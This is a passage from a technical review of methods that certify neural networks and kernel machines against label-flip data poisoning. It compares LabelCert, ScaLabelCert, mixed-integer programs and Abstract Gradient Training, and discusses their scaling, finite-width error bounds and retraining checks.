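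Parameters, activations and slopes are all unknowns, and the constraints multiply them together. This makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which is usually much harder to solve than a linear one. Unlike LabelCert, the MIQCP does not require the training problem to be convex. It models each training step, so it remains correct for a run that stops early or gets stuck.

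If the solver stops early, its best solution is still a real attack, and its proven upper limit on the number of errors is a conservative certificate. The certificate is exact when the attack causes as many errors as the limit allows.

A ReLU unit whose input is exactly zero satisfies the constraints with both $a=0$ and $a=1$, so the solver may use whichever slope favours the attacker, while training software always uses the same one. This can make the certificate conservative but not false. To separate the classes, the program also requires each test score to be either at least 0 or at most −ε, for a small constant ε. This excludes any labelling that puts a test score between −ε and 0, which can make the certificate false, so ε should be no larger than the solver's tolerance requires.

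### One seed and one order

The certificate assumes that training starts from the same initial parameters and presents the examples in the same order whatever the attacker does, so a relabelled example keeps its place in its batch. Sosnin and colleagues state that the guarantee applies to a specific random seed. If a developer reshuffles the data and trains again, the old certificate no longer applies, even if the labels are the same.

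For a network that already exists, it is reasonable to ask whether this training run would have produced the same prediction from other labels. The certificate assumes that the attacker knows the seed, the architecture and the whole dataset. An attacker who has to choose labels before the developer picks a seed is weaker, so the certified number of errors may overstate what such an attacker can achieve on this run. The certificate gives no limit for other seeds, and covering five possible seeds takes five programs.

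### How the program grows

Certifying ten training steps with batches of 32, for a network with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units, takes one binary variable per hidden unit for each example in each batch, or 10 × 32 × 16 = 5,120. The hinge loss adds one per example in each batch, or 320. If no example appears twice, there are also 320 labels to choose. For the same 320 labels, LabelCert's program has 960 binary variables, regardless of the network's width or the length of training.

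Products of two continuous variables make the program harder still. With label flips and fixed features, the ten-step program has 5,120 of them, each multiplying an output weight by an activation. LabelCert's method can make all the other products linear, because each contains a factor that can only be −1, 0 or 1. The first step is easier than the rest because its parameters are known constants, so a solver can compute 512 of the activation variables in advance.

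Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that the number of binary variables in a closely related program grows as $WLBT+N$, for $L$ layers of $W$ units, $T$ steps with batches of $B$, and $N$ training examples. Because $BT$ is the number of examples the run processes, using fewer, larger batches for the same number of epochs does not reduce the number of activation variables. Ten epochs on the 60,000 training images of MNIST would need 9.6 million activation variables, even with only 16 hidden units.

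Sosnin and colleagues (2025) note that the program's quadratic constraints can't exactly express cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Optimisers such as Adam require extra variables and constraints at every step.

### What the solver managed

All the experiments in Sosnin and colleagues (2026) use a single linear layer, which is a linear SVM with the hinge loss and linear regression with the squared loss. The certified models have no hidden units, so the experiments did not use the ReLU constraints. Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as exact certification for small, linear models. They ran Gurobi 13.0 on each problem with a limit of one hour and eight threads.

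| Data | Training examples | Features | Test examples | Attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes of flowers | 80 | 4 | 20 | replace whole examples | 8 |
| Diabetes, a regression task | 320 | 10 | 89 | shift numerical labels by up to 0.5 | 50 |
| Halfmoons, synthetic | 100 | 9 | 40 | flip labels | optimum proved up to 5 |

Halfmoons has two features, which the researchers expanded into nine polynomial ones so that a linear model could separate the classes. Of the three experiments, only this one has label flips in the sense used here. The solver found the provably worst attack for budgets of up to five flips. From six flips on, it ran out of time and returned a valid but possibly pessimistic bound. The researchers attribute this to weaker relaxations, the simplified problems the solver uses to rule out attacks, which become less informative at larger budgets.

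On the Diabetes dataset, the attacker tried to stop training from converging, with the average training loss over the whole run as the objective. The best attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. LabelCert has no counterpart to this attack because it has no training steps to disrupt.

The Iris experiment tested three ways of speeding up the solver on a 16-step training run (four epochs with batches of 20). The first narrows the limits on the test scores. Doing this separately for each test point would take 40 optimisation problems, two per point. The researchers instead let the solver choose any test point, so two problems give limits valid for all of them. The second applies to attacks that replace whole examples. It keeps the clean examples separate from the attacker's, so that the very wide limits needed for arbitrary data do not loosen the constraints on clean data. Both helped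 the solver prove its bound sooner but hardly improved the attacks it found.

The third is a local search that takes the best attack so far and swaps a few poisoned examples for clean ones. It retrains many candidates at once on a graphics card and passes any improvement to the solver. This substantially shortened the time to a proven optimum. For label flips, the search can also prove optimality without the solver by trying every possible set of flips, but the researchers say this works only for very small budgets, such as four flips or fewer.

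Enumeration could probably go further. Halfmoons has 79 million labellings within five flips and 1.3 billion within six. On the Iris schedule, one training run over 100 examples would take 20 steps and about 8,000 multiplications, because the model has only ten parameters. At a trillion multiplications per second, well below the peak of a modern graphics card, checking every labelling within six flips would take about ten seconds, and within eight flips about half an hour. Real code would be slower, as the researchers' own search evidently was. Even so, the solver seems to have no advantage here, as with LabelCert's 20-label graphs.

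The program's main advantage is the range of attacks it can handle. Enumeration cannot cover every change an attacker could make to the features, because features can vary continuously. For label flips on a linear model with the hinge loss, every product contains a binary factor, so the program could be rewritten as a MILP.

### Keeping a box around the parameters

Because the exact program is so limited, most researchers studying finite networks accept a conservative certificate. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every parameter and updates both at each training step. The bounds form a box that contains the parameters from every possible poisoned run.

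At each step, AGT first bounds the gradient of every example in the batch for all parameters in the current box. It passes intervals forward through the network and then backward, and it can tighten the forward pass with CROWN, a method that bounds each unit by linear functions. For a given parameter, let $\delta_i^U$ be the upper limit on example $i$'s gradient with its own label, and $\tilde\delta_i^U$ the limit if the attacker may also flip the label. The average gradient over a batch of $b$ examples is then at most

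$$\Delta^U=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_i^U+\text{the sum of the } r \text{ largest values of } \tilde\delta_i^U-\delta_i^U\Big).$$

AGT computes a lower limit $\Delta^L$ in the same way and sets

$$\theta^L\leftarrow\theta^L-\alpha\Delta^U,\qquad \theta^U\leftarrow\theta^U-\alpha\Delta^L .$$

When training ends, the method bounds each class's score over the final box. A prediction is safe if the lower limit for its class exceeds the upper limits for all the others. The same box works for the whole test set, but each flip budget needs its own run. According to Sosnin and colleagues (2024), the method usually takes less than twice as much computation as ordinary training.

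A one-parameter model shows how the box becomes too large. Let the score be $wx$, with $w$ starting at 0. Every training input is 1, every label is +1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ and the learning rate is ½. Each step uses three new examples, and the attacker can flip one label in the whole dataset. Each step replaces $w$ with $\tfrac12w+\tfrac12\bar y$, where the batch's average label $\bar y$ is 1 if the batch is clean and 1/3 if it contains the flipped label.

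| Range for $w$ | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| Each step solved exactly, with a box kept in between | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0.17 to 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.92 | −0.21 to 1.38 |

All three methods agree after the first step. In the second, the gradient $w-\bar y$ is at most 1/6, when $w=1/2$ and $\bar y=1/3$. Interval arithmetic subtracts half of this from the smallest possible $w$, which is 1/6, and gets 1/12, or about 0.08. But this assumes that $w$ is 1/2 in the gradient and 1/6 in the parameter being updated. In a real run both are the same number, and a larger $w$ makes the gradient larger, so the update subtracts more. The true update therefore halves any uncertainty from earlier steps, whereas the interval update multiplies it by 1.5. By the third step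 the interval contains negative values, so the certificate fails for a test input of 1, although no single flip can bring $w$ below 0.54.

The middle row is also too wide, for another reason. A box does not record whether the attacker has already used the flip, so the calculation allows one flip in every batch. AGT has the same weakness. It allows up to $r$ poisoned examples in each batch, but its guarantee covers only $r$ poisoned examples in the whole dataset.

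Networks with many parameters add a third source of slack. AGT picks the $r$ most damaging flips separately for each parameter, so it may flip one set of labels to push the first weight up and a different set to push the second weight down, which no single attack could do.

### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the first kind of slack. It encodes one training step as a mixed-integer bilinear program in which the old parameter is the same variable wherever it appears. The solver minimises and maximises each updated parameter in turn, and these bounds form the box for the next step, as in the middle row of the table. Because the program keeps the connection between a parameter and its gradient, the box can shrink as well as grow.

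Lorenz and colleagues perturbed features in their experiments, so their results are only indirect evidence about label flips. On a two-moons dataset, with a two-layer network of 20 hidden units, MIBP-Cert matched the interval methods for tiny perturbations. When every feature could change by 0.01, it certified 81.4% of test points as correct, against 69.0% for AGT and 71.5% for FullCert, an earlier interval method. With the same perturbation on a breast cancer dataset of 369 training examples and 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

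Exact certification requires solving two optimisation problems per parameter at every training step, or 204 for the two-moons network, which has 102 parameters. At the smallest perturbation, an epoch took 19 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for AGT. The time also rises faster than the size of the network, from 0.75 seconds per epoch with 27 parameters to 27.7 seconds with 152. The attacker's strength matters even more. Over the first two steps, the solver explored 4 branches with a batch of 10 and a perturbation of 0.01, and 174,552 with a batch of 100 and a perturbation of 0.1.

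Lorenz and colleagues justify keeping a box between steps by saying that tight bounds on a trained network are $\Sigma_2^P$-hard to compute, which would make the problem harder than NP, as is generally believed. This seems too pessimistic for label flips on a fixed training run. One training run is enough to check a proposed attack, as with LabelCert, so the problem is in NP.

Sosnin and colleagues (2025) propose a rolling window as an intermediate option between encoding a single step and encoding the whole run. It encodes the last few steps together and keeps a box only for the earlier ones. In the example above, a window of two steps would give the true range after step 2. They also replace each product $ab$ with linear bounds. If $a$ and $b$ can each range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the linear bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.5. The resulting program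 is much easier to solve, and its answers are still sound.

### How far the conservative bounds reach

AGT can certify much larger networks than the exact program can, but mainly when most of the network is frozen. In their largest experiment, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) certified the fine-tuning of PilotNet, which predicts steering angles from road images. They trained its convolutional layers on videos they assumed were clean, then froze those layers and trained only the three fully connected layers, of 100, 50 and 10 units, on one new video. The attacker could alter only the steering labels in that video.

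A medical experiment had the same design. A network pretrained on retinal scans was fine-tuned to recognise a further disease, with only its 100-unit dense layer updated. Each batch held 6,000 images, half of them showing the new disease. With about 600 flipped labels per batch, or 20% of the new-disease images, the guaranteed accuracy fell to its level before fine-tuning, so beyond that point the certificate can't show that fine-tuning improved accuracy.

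On MNIST, the same researchers reduced each image to 32 features and compared AGT with two ensemble methods under label flips. AGT did better than randomised smoothing when few labels were flipped. It did not do better than partition aggregation in any setting, but it certifies an ordinary model instead of an ensemble of 3,000.

The bounds get looser with small batches, long training, deep or wide networks and many classes. Large batches help because $r$ flips make up a smaller share of each average. Label flips loosen the bounds especially for classifiers, since a flip moves the label across its entire range. For a two-moons classifier with 128 hidden units, allowing five flipped labels made the bounds about as wide as allowing small changes to the features of 200 examples.

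Conservative methods do worst on small datasets. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) report that existing conservative methods certified a test accuracy of 0% in their experiments, but the exact program could prove useful guarantees for the same linear models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also report that the gradient bounds become vacuous within a few training iterations, particularly with several classes.

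### ScaLabelCert against gradient bounds on CIFAR-10

Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared ScaLabelCert with AGT on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR features for both. For AGT, they trained a linear layer on the features for two epochs and tried several levels of gradient clipping, which caps each example's influence on an update. For ScaLabelCert, they used an infinitely wide network with one linear hidden layer. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every level of clipping, which they attribute to AGT's loose bounds.

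This is a fair comparison of two complete methods, each with its own model and certificate. ScaLabelCert is the better choice for a developer who already has SimCLR features and wants the largest guarantee against label flips. But the experiment doesn't measure how loose AGT's bounds are, because the two models differ. ScaLabelCert's is essentially a nearest-centroid classifier, while AGT's is trained with two epochs of gradient descent. Part of the gap may be a real difference in robustness. Much of it probably comes from AGT's loose bounds, given how quickly intervals grow, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

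A cleaner test is possible, because one common kind of finite training run has an exact certificate that is cheap to compute. Suppose a developer trains a linear layer on fixed features with the squared loss. Each step of stochastic gradient descent is then

$$w^{(t+1)}=\Big(I-\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)w^{(t)}+\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i}y_ix_i ,$$

where the sums run over the current batch. The labels appear only in the last term, and nothing multiplies one label by another. After any number of steps, the score of a test point therefore has the form $c+\sum_i\beta_iy_i$, where $c$ and the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the features, the seed and the training schedule but not on the labels. Each flip shifts the score by a fixed amount, so ScaLabelCert's sort finds the smallest attack.

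The certificate is exact for the actual run, up to rounding, and requires no assumption about width. Computing the weights takes one backward pass through the training steps per test point, which is feasible for a few hundred features and 50,000 images. The score stays linear in the labels with momentum and weight decay, but not with Adam. Running AGT on the same layer would show how far its certified radii fall below the exact ones. As with the other CIFAR-10 certificates, the features must come from a network trained without these labels.

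### Who was first

Two groups say they produced the first exact certificate. Sabanayagam and colleagues claim this for LabelCert (2024). Mohgaonkar and colleagues repeat this claim about LabelCert and claim the first polynomial-time version for ScaLabelCert. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues wrote that their program enables "the first exact certification of training-time robustness". The two claims to the first exact certificate are compatible because they concern different models.

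| Method | What it certifies | Attacks | Largest exact result for label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelCert (2024) | an infinitely wide network at the end of training | label flips | 120 labels, six classes |
| ScaLabelCert (2026) | an infinitely wide network with a small C or the squared loss | label flips | 60,000 labels, ten classes |
| MIQCP (2026) | one gradient-descent run from a fixed seed | changed labels, altered features, replaced examples | 100 labels, five flips, a linear model |

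Sosnin and colleagues (2026) set LabelCert aside because its kernel is exact only at infinite width, and they say it may give incomplete guarantees for finite networks. This understates the problem, because an error in the approximation could also make a certificate false. Their own claim is strongest for their formulation, which covers finite ReLU networks. In the experiments, however, both groups' integer programs certified similar classifiers. LabelCert with a linear kernel certifies a fully trained linear SVM, and the Halfmoons experiment certifies a linear SVM after a fixed number of training steps.

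Sosnin and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar formulation, writing an entire training run as one MIQCP. They used it to find the smallest and largest value of each final parameter. These bounds again form a box, which contains combinations of parameters that no labelling produces. The later program avoids this loss of precision by including the test predictions.

Both claims also leave out brute force, which means retraining on every allowed labelling. Lingam and colleagues tried all 38 single flips on a small graph. With a fixed seed, the same procedure would have shown exactly which predictions one flip could change. Brute force works for any architecture, loss and optimiser, as long as training is deterministic. For finite networks with hidden layers, it is still the only exact method that these experiments show to work.

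## Checking that a certificate holds for the network in use

LabelCert and ScaLabelCert certify kernel machines. A developer who deploys an ordinary network needs separate evidence that the network behaves like the certified kernel machine when trained on the clean labels and on every labelling the attacker could choose.

The easiest check is to train both models on the clean labels and compare their predictions. Where they disagree, the certificate covers a prediction that the network does not make. Disagreement can be common even when the architectures match. On CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues trained a finite convolutional network that was about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than its infinite version, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 5.5% of the test images.

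### Width and the missing constants

At finite width, a trained network's score differs from the SVM's by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Gosch et al. and Sabanayagam et al. both rely on this bound, which holds with probability approaching 1 as $w$ grows.

The expression is about 0.22 at a width of 1,024, 0.09 at 10,000 and 0.014 at one million. The width must grow from 1,024 to about 6,600 to halve the value. The bound on the error in the score is this value multiplied by an unknown constant. At a width of 1,024, the error would be at most 0.02 if the constant were 0.1, but could be as large as 22 if it were 100. The formula for the probability contains another unknown constant. Sabanayagam and colleagues explain that research on the NTK has mostly given orders of magnitude, and they call finding the constants an open question. Until the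 constants are known, no finite network has a numerical guarantee, and nobody can check whether a particular network is "sufficiently wide".

The proof behind the bound also doesn't cover some common networks. Chen and colleagues assume that each layer is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks because ReLU has a corner. A network with linear activations, like the one ScaLabelCert certified on CIFAR-10, meets this condition. Chen and colleagues also assume that the slope of the loss changes smoothly. The hinge loss has a corner, but it does no harm with ScaLabelCert's small C because no training example reaches it.

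Certifying a very wide network directly with interval bounds gives a much weaker certificate than certifying the infinite network through its kernel. Chen and colleagues tested both methods against small disturbances of test images of zeros and ones from MNIST. All their networks had the same accuracy, but the average disturbance that interval bounds could certify fell from 0.0073 at a width of 1,000 to 0.0003 at a width of one million. The kernel method certified an average of 0.0080 for the infinite network. The interval bounds were therefore loosest for the networks that should be closest to the kernel machine.

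### Small margins fail first

Suppose the network's score never differs from the SVM's by more than $e$, whatever the labels. Let $m(r)$ be the lowest score that $r$ label flips can force on the SVM, with the sign chosen so that positive scores agree with the clean prediction. LabelCert computes $m(r)$ as its optimum. If $m(r)$ is above $e$, the network's prediction also withstands $r$ flips. If $m(r)$ is below $-e$, the worst attack on the SVM also works on the network. For values in between, the certificate doesn't determine whether $r$ flips can change the network's prediction. With several classes, the predicted class must keep a lead of more than $2e$, because its score and a rival's can each be off by $e$.

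The margin that matters is the one left after the attack. At the certified radius it is often tiny, because one more flip is enough to change the prediction. Suppose an SVM has a small C and 100 training labels. The test point has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 50 examples of its own class and 0.29 to each of the 50 others, so its clean score is $25C-14.5C=10.5C$. Each well-chosen flip lowers the score by $C$. Ten flips leave $0.5C$ and an eleventh changes the prediction, so the exact radius is 10. If the network's score can be off by up to $2C$, the prediction is guaranteed to hold for only 8 flips.

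For models whose score is a fixed weighted sum of the labels, an error of 10% of the clean score reduces the radius by roughly 10% or more. The reduction can be larger because the attacker's last flips change the score least, so it takes more of them to add up to the error. Anyone who applies a wide-network certificate to a real network should claim less than the exact radius.

### Where C belongs in the error bound

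Sabanayagam and colleagues also give a bound for specific architectures. For a network of depth $L$ whose activation has a slope of at most $\rho$, and whose parameters stay within a distance $R$ of their starting values, the error is of order

$$\frac{R^{3L+1}\rho}{C}\cdot\varepsilon(w),$$

where $\varepsilon(w)$ shrinks as the width grows. The exponent makes the bound very sensitive to how far the parameters move. Doubling $R$ multiplies it by 16 at depth 1 and by 8,192 at depth 4.

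If C were in the denominator, the bound would be unfavorable for ScaLabelCert, because halving a small C would double the error bound and halve the scores, making the bound four times as large relative to the scores.

C seems to belong in the numerator of the bound, not the denominator. The derivation follows Chen and colleagues, whose bound has λ in the denominator, where λ multiplies the penalty on the output weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues write the same penalty with a factor of $1/C$, so λ equals $1/C$ and C should move to the numerator. Gosch and colleagues instead multiply the hinge loss by C, so λ equals 1 and the slope of the loss equals C, which also puts C in the numerator.

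A direct calculation for small C gives the same answer. Let $K_\tau(x,x_i)$ be the network's own kernel at training time τ, that is, the inner product of its gradients at that moment. If the network and the SVM start from the same output and no example reaches the margin, their scores $f$ and $g$ satisfy

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}(f-g)=-(f-g)+C\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde y_i\,\big(K_\tau(x,x_i)-Q(x,x_i)\big).$$

If $\delta_i$ is the largest difference between $K_\tau(x,x_i)$ and $Q(x,x_i)$ during training, the scores can never differ by more than $C\sum_i\delta_i$. The SVM's score is itself proportional to C, so C cancels, and the prediction on a given labelling is safe if

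$$\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde y_i\,Q_{ti}\;>\;\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i .$$

In the example with 100 labels, a difference of 0.02 in every kernel entry gives the error of $2C$ that reduced the radius from 10 to 8. With a difference of 0.105, the inequality no longer guarantees even the clean prediction.

Small scores still cause a practical problem, because the network's random starting output can outweigh them. That output is typically around 1, and regularised training shrinks it only gradually, by a factor of $e^{-\tau}$. If the final score is 0.01, what remains of a starting output of 1 is larger than the score until $\tau$ reaches 4.6. A developer can avoid this by creating hidden units in identical pairs and giving the two units in each pair opposite output weights, so that the starting output is exactly zero.

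Chen and colleagues prove that the network converges quickly if the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix is at least $2/C$. ScaLabelCert's condition on $C$ rules out eigenvalues that large, because it limits every eigenvalue of the certifier's kernel matrix to $1/C$. Training may still converge, but the developer has to check separately that the scores have stopped changing.

### Regularisation can change the kernel

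In Chen and colleagues' derivation, the penalty on the output weights draws every score towards zero by shrinking those weights. The hidden layers' share of the kernel is proportional to the squares of the output weights, so it shrinks too, and extra width does not solve this problem.

The proof that the kernel stays constant assumes that the parameters remain within a fixed distance of their starting values, and that this distance doesn't depend on the network's width. In the proof's scaling, each output weight starts at a size of about 1. Halving 10,000 such weights moves the parameters by about 50, and this movement grows with the square root of the width. The assumption therefore seems to fail once regularisation has noticeably shrunk the output layer.

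Chen and colleagues' experiment would probably not have shown this, because they used λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step shrank the output weights by at most 0.01%, so halving them would have taken about 6,900 steps.

In the network with one hidden ReLU layer, the hidden and output weights each contribute half of an input's similarity to itself, but only the output weights contribute to the similarity of two inputs at a right angle. If the hidden weights' share disappears, the similarity of two such inputs rises from 16% to 32% of an input's similarity to itself. Distant training examples gain influence, and the certified radius can change. ScaLabelCert's linear CIFAR-10 network avoids this problem when C is small. Its two shares are equal for every pair of inputs, so losing one halves every similarity and leaves the predictions unchanged.

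A developer can detect the effect by comparing the size of the output weights before and after training. One remedy is to replace the penalty on the size of the output weights with a penalty on the distance of all the weights from their starting values, which matches the penalty in the kernel machine. Stopping early also works when C is small, because the SVM's predicted class is the same throughout training.

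### Features that depend on the labels

Practical networks adapt their internal features to the labels, which researchers call feature learning. A certificate with a fixed kernel leaves this out.

A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let $f(x)=a\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, with $a=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$ at the start of training. The similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+a^2\,x\cdot x'$. We train the network on the two examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) in very small steps, using the squared loss without regularisation.

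| | Similarity of the two examples | Similarity of each to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 |
| After training on labels +1 and +1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After training on labels +1 and −1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

When two examples have the same label, a training step that raises one example's score also raises the other's, but after a single label flip the same step lowers the other's score. A fixed kernel would give a similarity of 0 in both cases.

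The effect weakens as a network gets wider, but only if the weights are scaled as NTK theory requires. In the mean-field scaling, another way of setting the size of the weights, features keep changing at any width. Chen and colleagues restrict their results to the linear regime, in which the kernel stays fixed, and suggest the mean-field case for future work. A developer should therefore check how the weights are scaled as well as the network's width.

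The direct test is to compute the network's own kernel before and after training and compare both with the kernel in the certificate. Some of the training runs should use poisoned labels, because an attack can change which features the network learns. The experiments with LabelCert and ScaLabelCert cover only the infinite-width case, so they don't show how large the difference usually is.

### Assumptions outside the mathematics

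Some failures cannot be detected from the kernel or the solver's output. Mohgaonkar and colleagues assume the unlabelled data is trustworthy. If an attacker has tampered with the images or the pretrained feature extractor, the certifier computes a valid radius for the wrong kernel.

A developer can test whether labels influence the features by shuffling the training labels, rerunning the whole feature pipeline and confirming that the kernel is identical. This detects an extractor fine-tuned on the labelled data, as well as feature selection or outlier removal that uses labels. It doesn't detect tampered images; to rule those out, the developer has to know where the data and the extractor came from. If the extractor was trained on another labelled dataset, the certificate doesn't cover label flips in that dataset.

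The choice of training examples can depend on labels too. Sabanayagam and colleagues picked ten labelled nodes from each class in most of their experiments, and the certificate covers only flips made after that selection. An attacker who flipped labels earlier might influence which nodes the developer trains on.

Tuning is the most likely reason for a certificate not to hold. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C by four-fold cross-validation on the labelled nodes. With 20 labels, each held-out label counts for five percentage points of accuracy. If two values of C lead to different predictions for a held-out node, flipping that node's label moves their accuracies five points in opposite directions, which can change the C the developer selects.

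The safest solution is to tune on a separate set of labels that the attacker cannot change. If no such set exists, the developer can certify every candidate value of C. A prediction is safe if every candidate makes it with the current labels and still makes it after any $r$ flips, because then it doesn't matter which candidate the poisoned tuning selects. This is conservative and multiplies the computing time by the number of candidates.

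ScaLabelCert does not require tuning C when C is small, because every value below a certain threshold gives the same classifier, and that threshold depends only on the features. Its kernel-regression version still requires choosing λ, so the same precautions apply.

### All seeds or one seed

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe their guarantees as holding in expectation over the network's random starting values. This expectation is the average in the kernel's definition, not a claim that most seeds give a robust network. At infinite width every seed gives the same kernel, so the average makes no difference, but at finite width each seed starts with its own kernel. Chen and colleagues' error bound compares a network with a kernel machine that uses the network's own starting kernel, so it doesn't cover the difference between that kernel and the average.

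With a small C, the score is proportional to the kernel, so the certified score is the average over seeds of the scores that networks would reach if each kept its starting kernel. This average can be positive even when one of the scores is negative. If three seeds give 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, the average is 0.2, but the third network predicts the other class. With a larger C, the SVM's weights also depend on the kernel, so the certified score is no longer this average.

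The single-seed certificate of Sosnin and colleagues avoids this problem and suits a developer who trains one network and keeps it.

Developers can bring a finite model closer to the average kernel by training several networks with different seeds and deploying the average of their scores. Averaging reduces the variation between seeds but does not remove feature learning, which can shift all the networks in the same direction.

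### Retraining on the worst flips

The most useful practical test is to train the finite network on the labels that the certifier considers most damaging. LabelCert's solver returns the labelling with the lowest score even when the prediction is robust. With ScaLabelCert, the worst $r$ flips are the first $r$ in the sorted list. The test has four steps:

1. Choose test points with a range of margins, including some with very small ones.
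2. For each point, take the worst labelling at the certified radius and the successful attack with one more flip.
3. Train the finite network on the clean labels and on both poisoned versions, using the same seeds for all three.
4. Compare the predicted classes and the scores with the kernel machine's.

With 100 test points and five seeds, this takes 1,000 poisoned runs and five clean ones. Testing a collective certificate takes only one poisoned run per seed, because the certificate gives a single worst labelling for the whole test set.

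| Result on the finite network | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A labelling within the certified radius changes the prediction | The certificate is false for this network and seed |
| The prediction survives the attack with one extra flip | This attack does not transfer, but another of the same size might |
| Clean predictions differ between seeds | The prediction is unstable even without an attack |
| The gap between the scores stays the same in wider networks | Width is not the main cause, so check the regulariser, the starting output and the scaling of the weights |

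For the last row, the developer needs to repeat some runs at several widths. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 units lowers $\ln w/\sqrt w$ by 40%, so a gap caused by limited width should shrink noticeably.

The scores are worth recording even when no prediction changes, because the largest observed gap between the network's scores and the kernel machine's is a rough estimate of $e$. The developer can use it to reduce the claimed radius as described above. Other labellings may produce a larger gap, so the reduced radius is still an estimate.

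A single failure refutes the certificate for that network, but the network could pass every test and still not be robust. The worst labelling for the kernel machine may not be the worst for the finite network, especially if the network learns different features from different labels. Success on a few seeds is also weak evidence. If one seed in five would fail, a test with five seeds misses the problem about a third of the time. Concluding with 95% confidence that fewer than one seed in 20 fails requires 59 seeds without a failure, and that conclusion applies only to the labelling tested.

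A stronger test also searches for attacks on the finite network itself, for example with a local search like that of Sosnin and colleagues. When there are very few labels, brute force can replace the test. With 20 labels in two classes, 210 training runs with poisoned labels cover every attack that flips one or two labels.

### What to report

A reader can judge a wide-network certificate only if the paper separates proofs about the kernel machine from observations of the deployed network. The entries on the right describe an invented two-class graph.

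| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Certified model | GCN with one hidden layer and infinite width, hinge loss, C = 0.05, no bias |
| Labels at risk | All 20 training labels, with C chosen on separate trusted labels |
| Flip budget | 2 flips, or 10% of the training labels |
| Type of certificate | Exact and sample-wise, with a score of zero counted as a successful attack |
| Result | Certified accuracy of 61% overall, 70% in one class and 48% in the other, with no undecided cases |
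| Features | Word counts, computed without labels from data assumed to be clean |
| Deployed network | 4,096 hidden units, one fixed seed, same clean prediction as the kernel machine for 96% of test nodes |
| Retraining test | 50 certified nodes, 10 seeds each, worst two flips: 4 of 500 runs changed the prediction |
| Claim | The radius is exact for the infinite network. The deployed network has no proven radius. |
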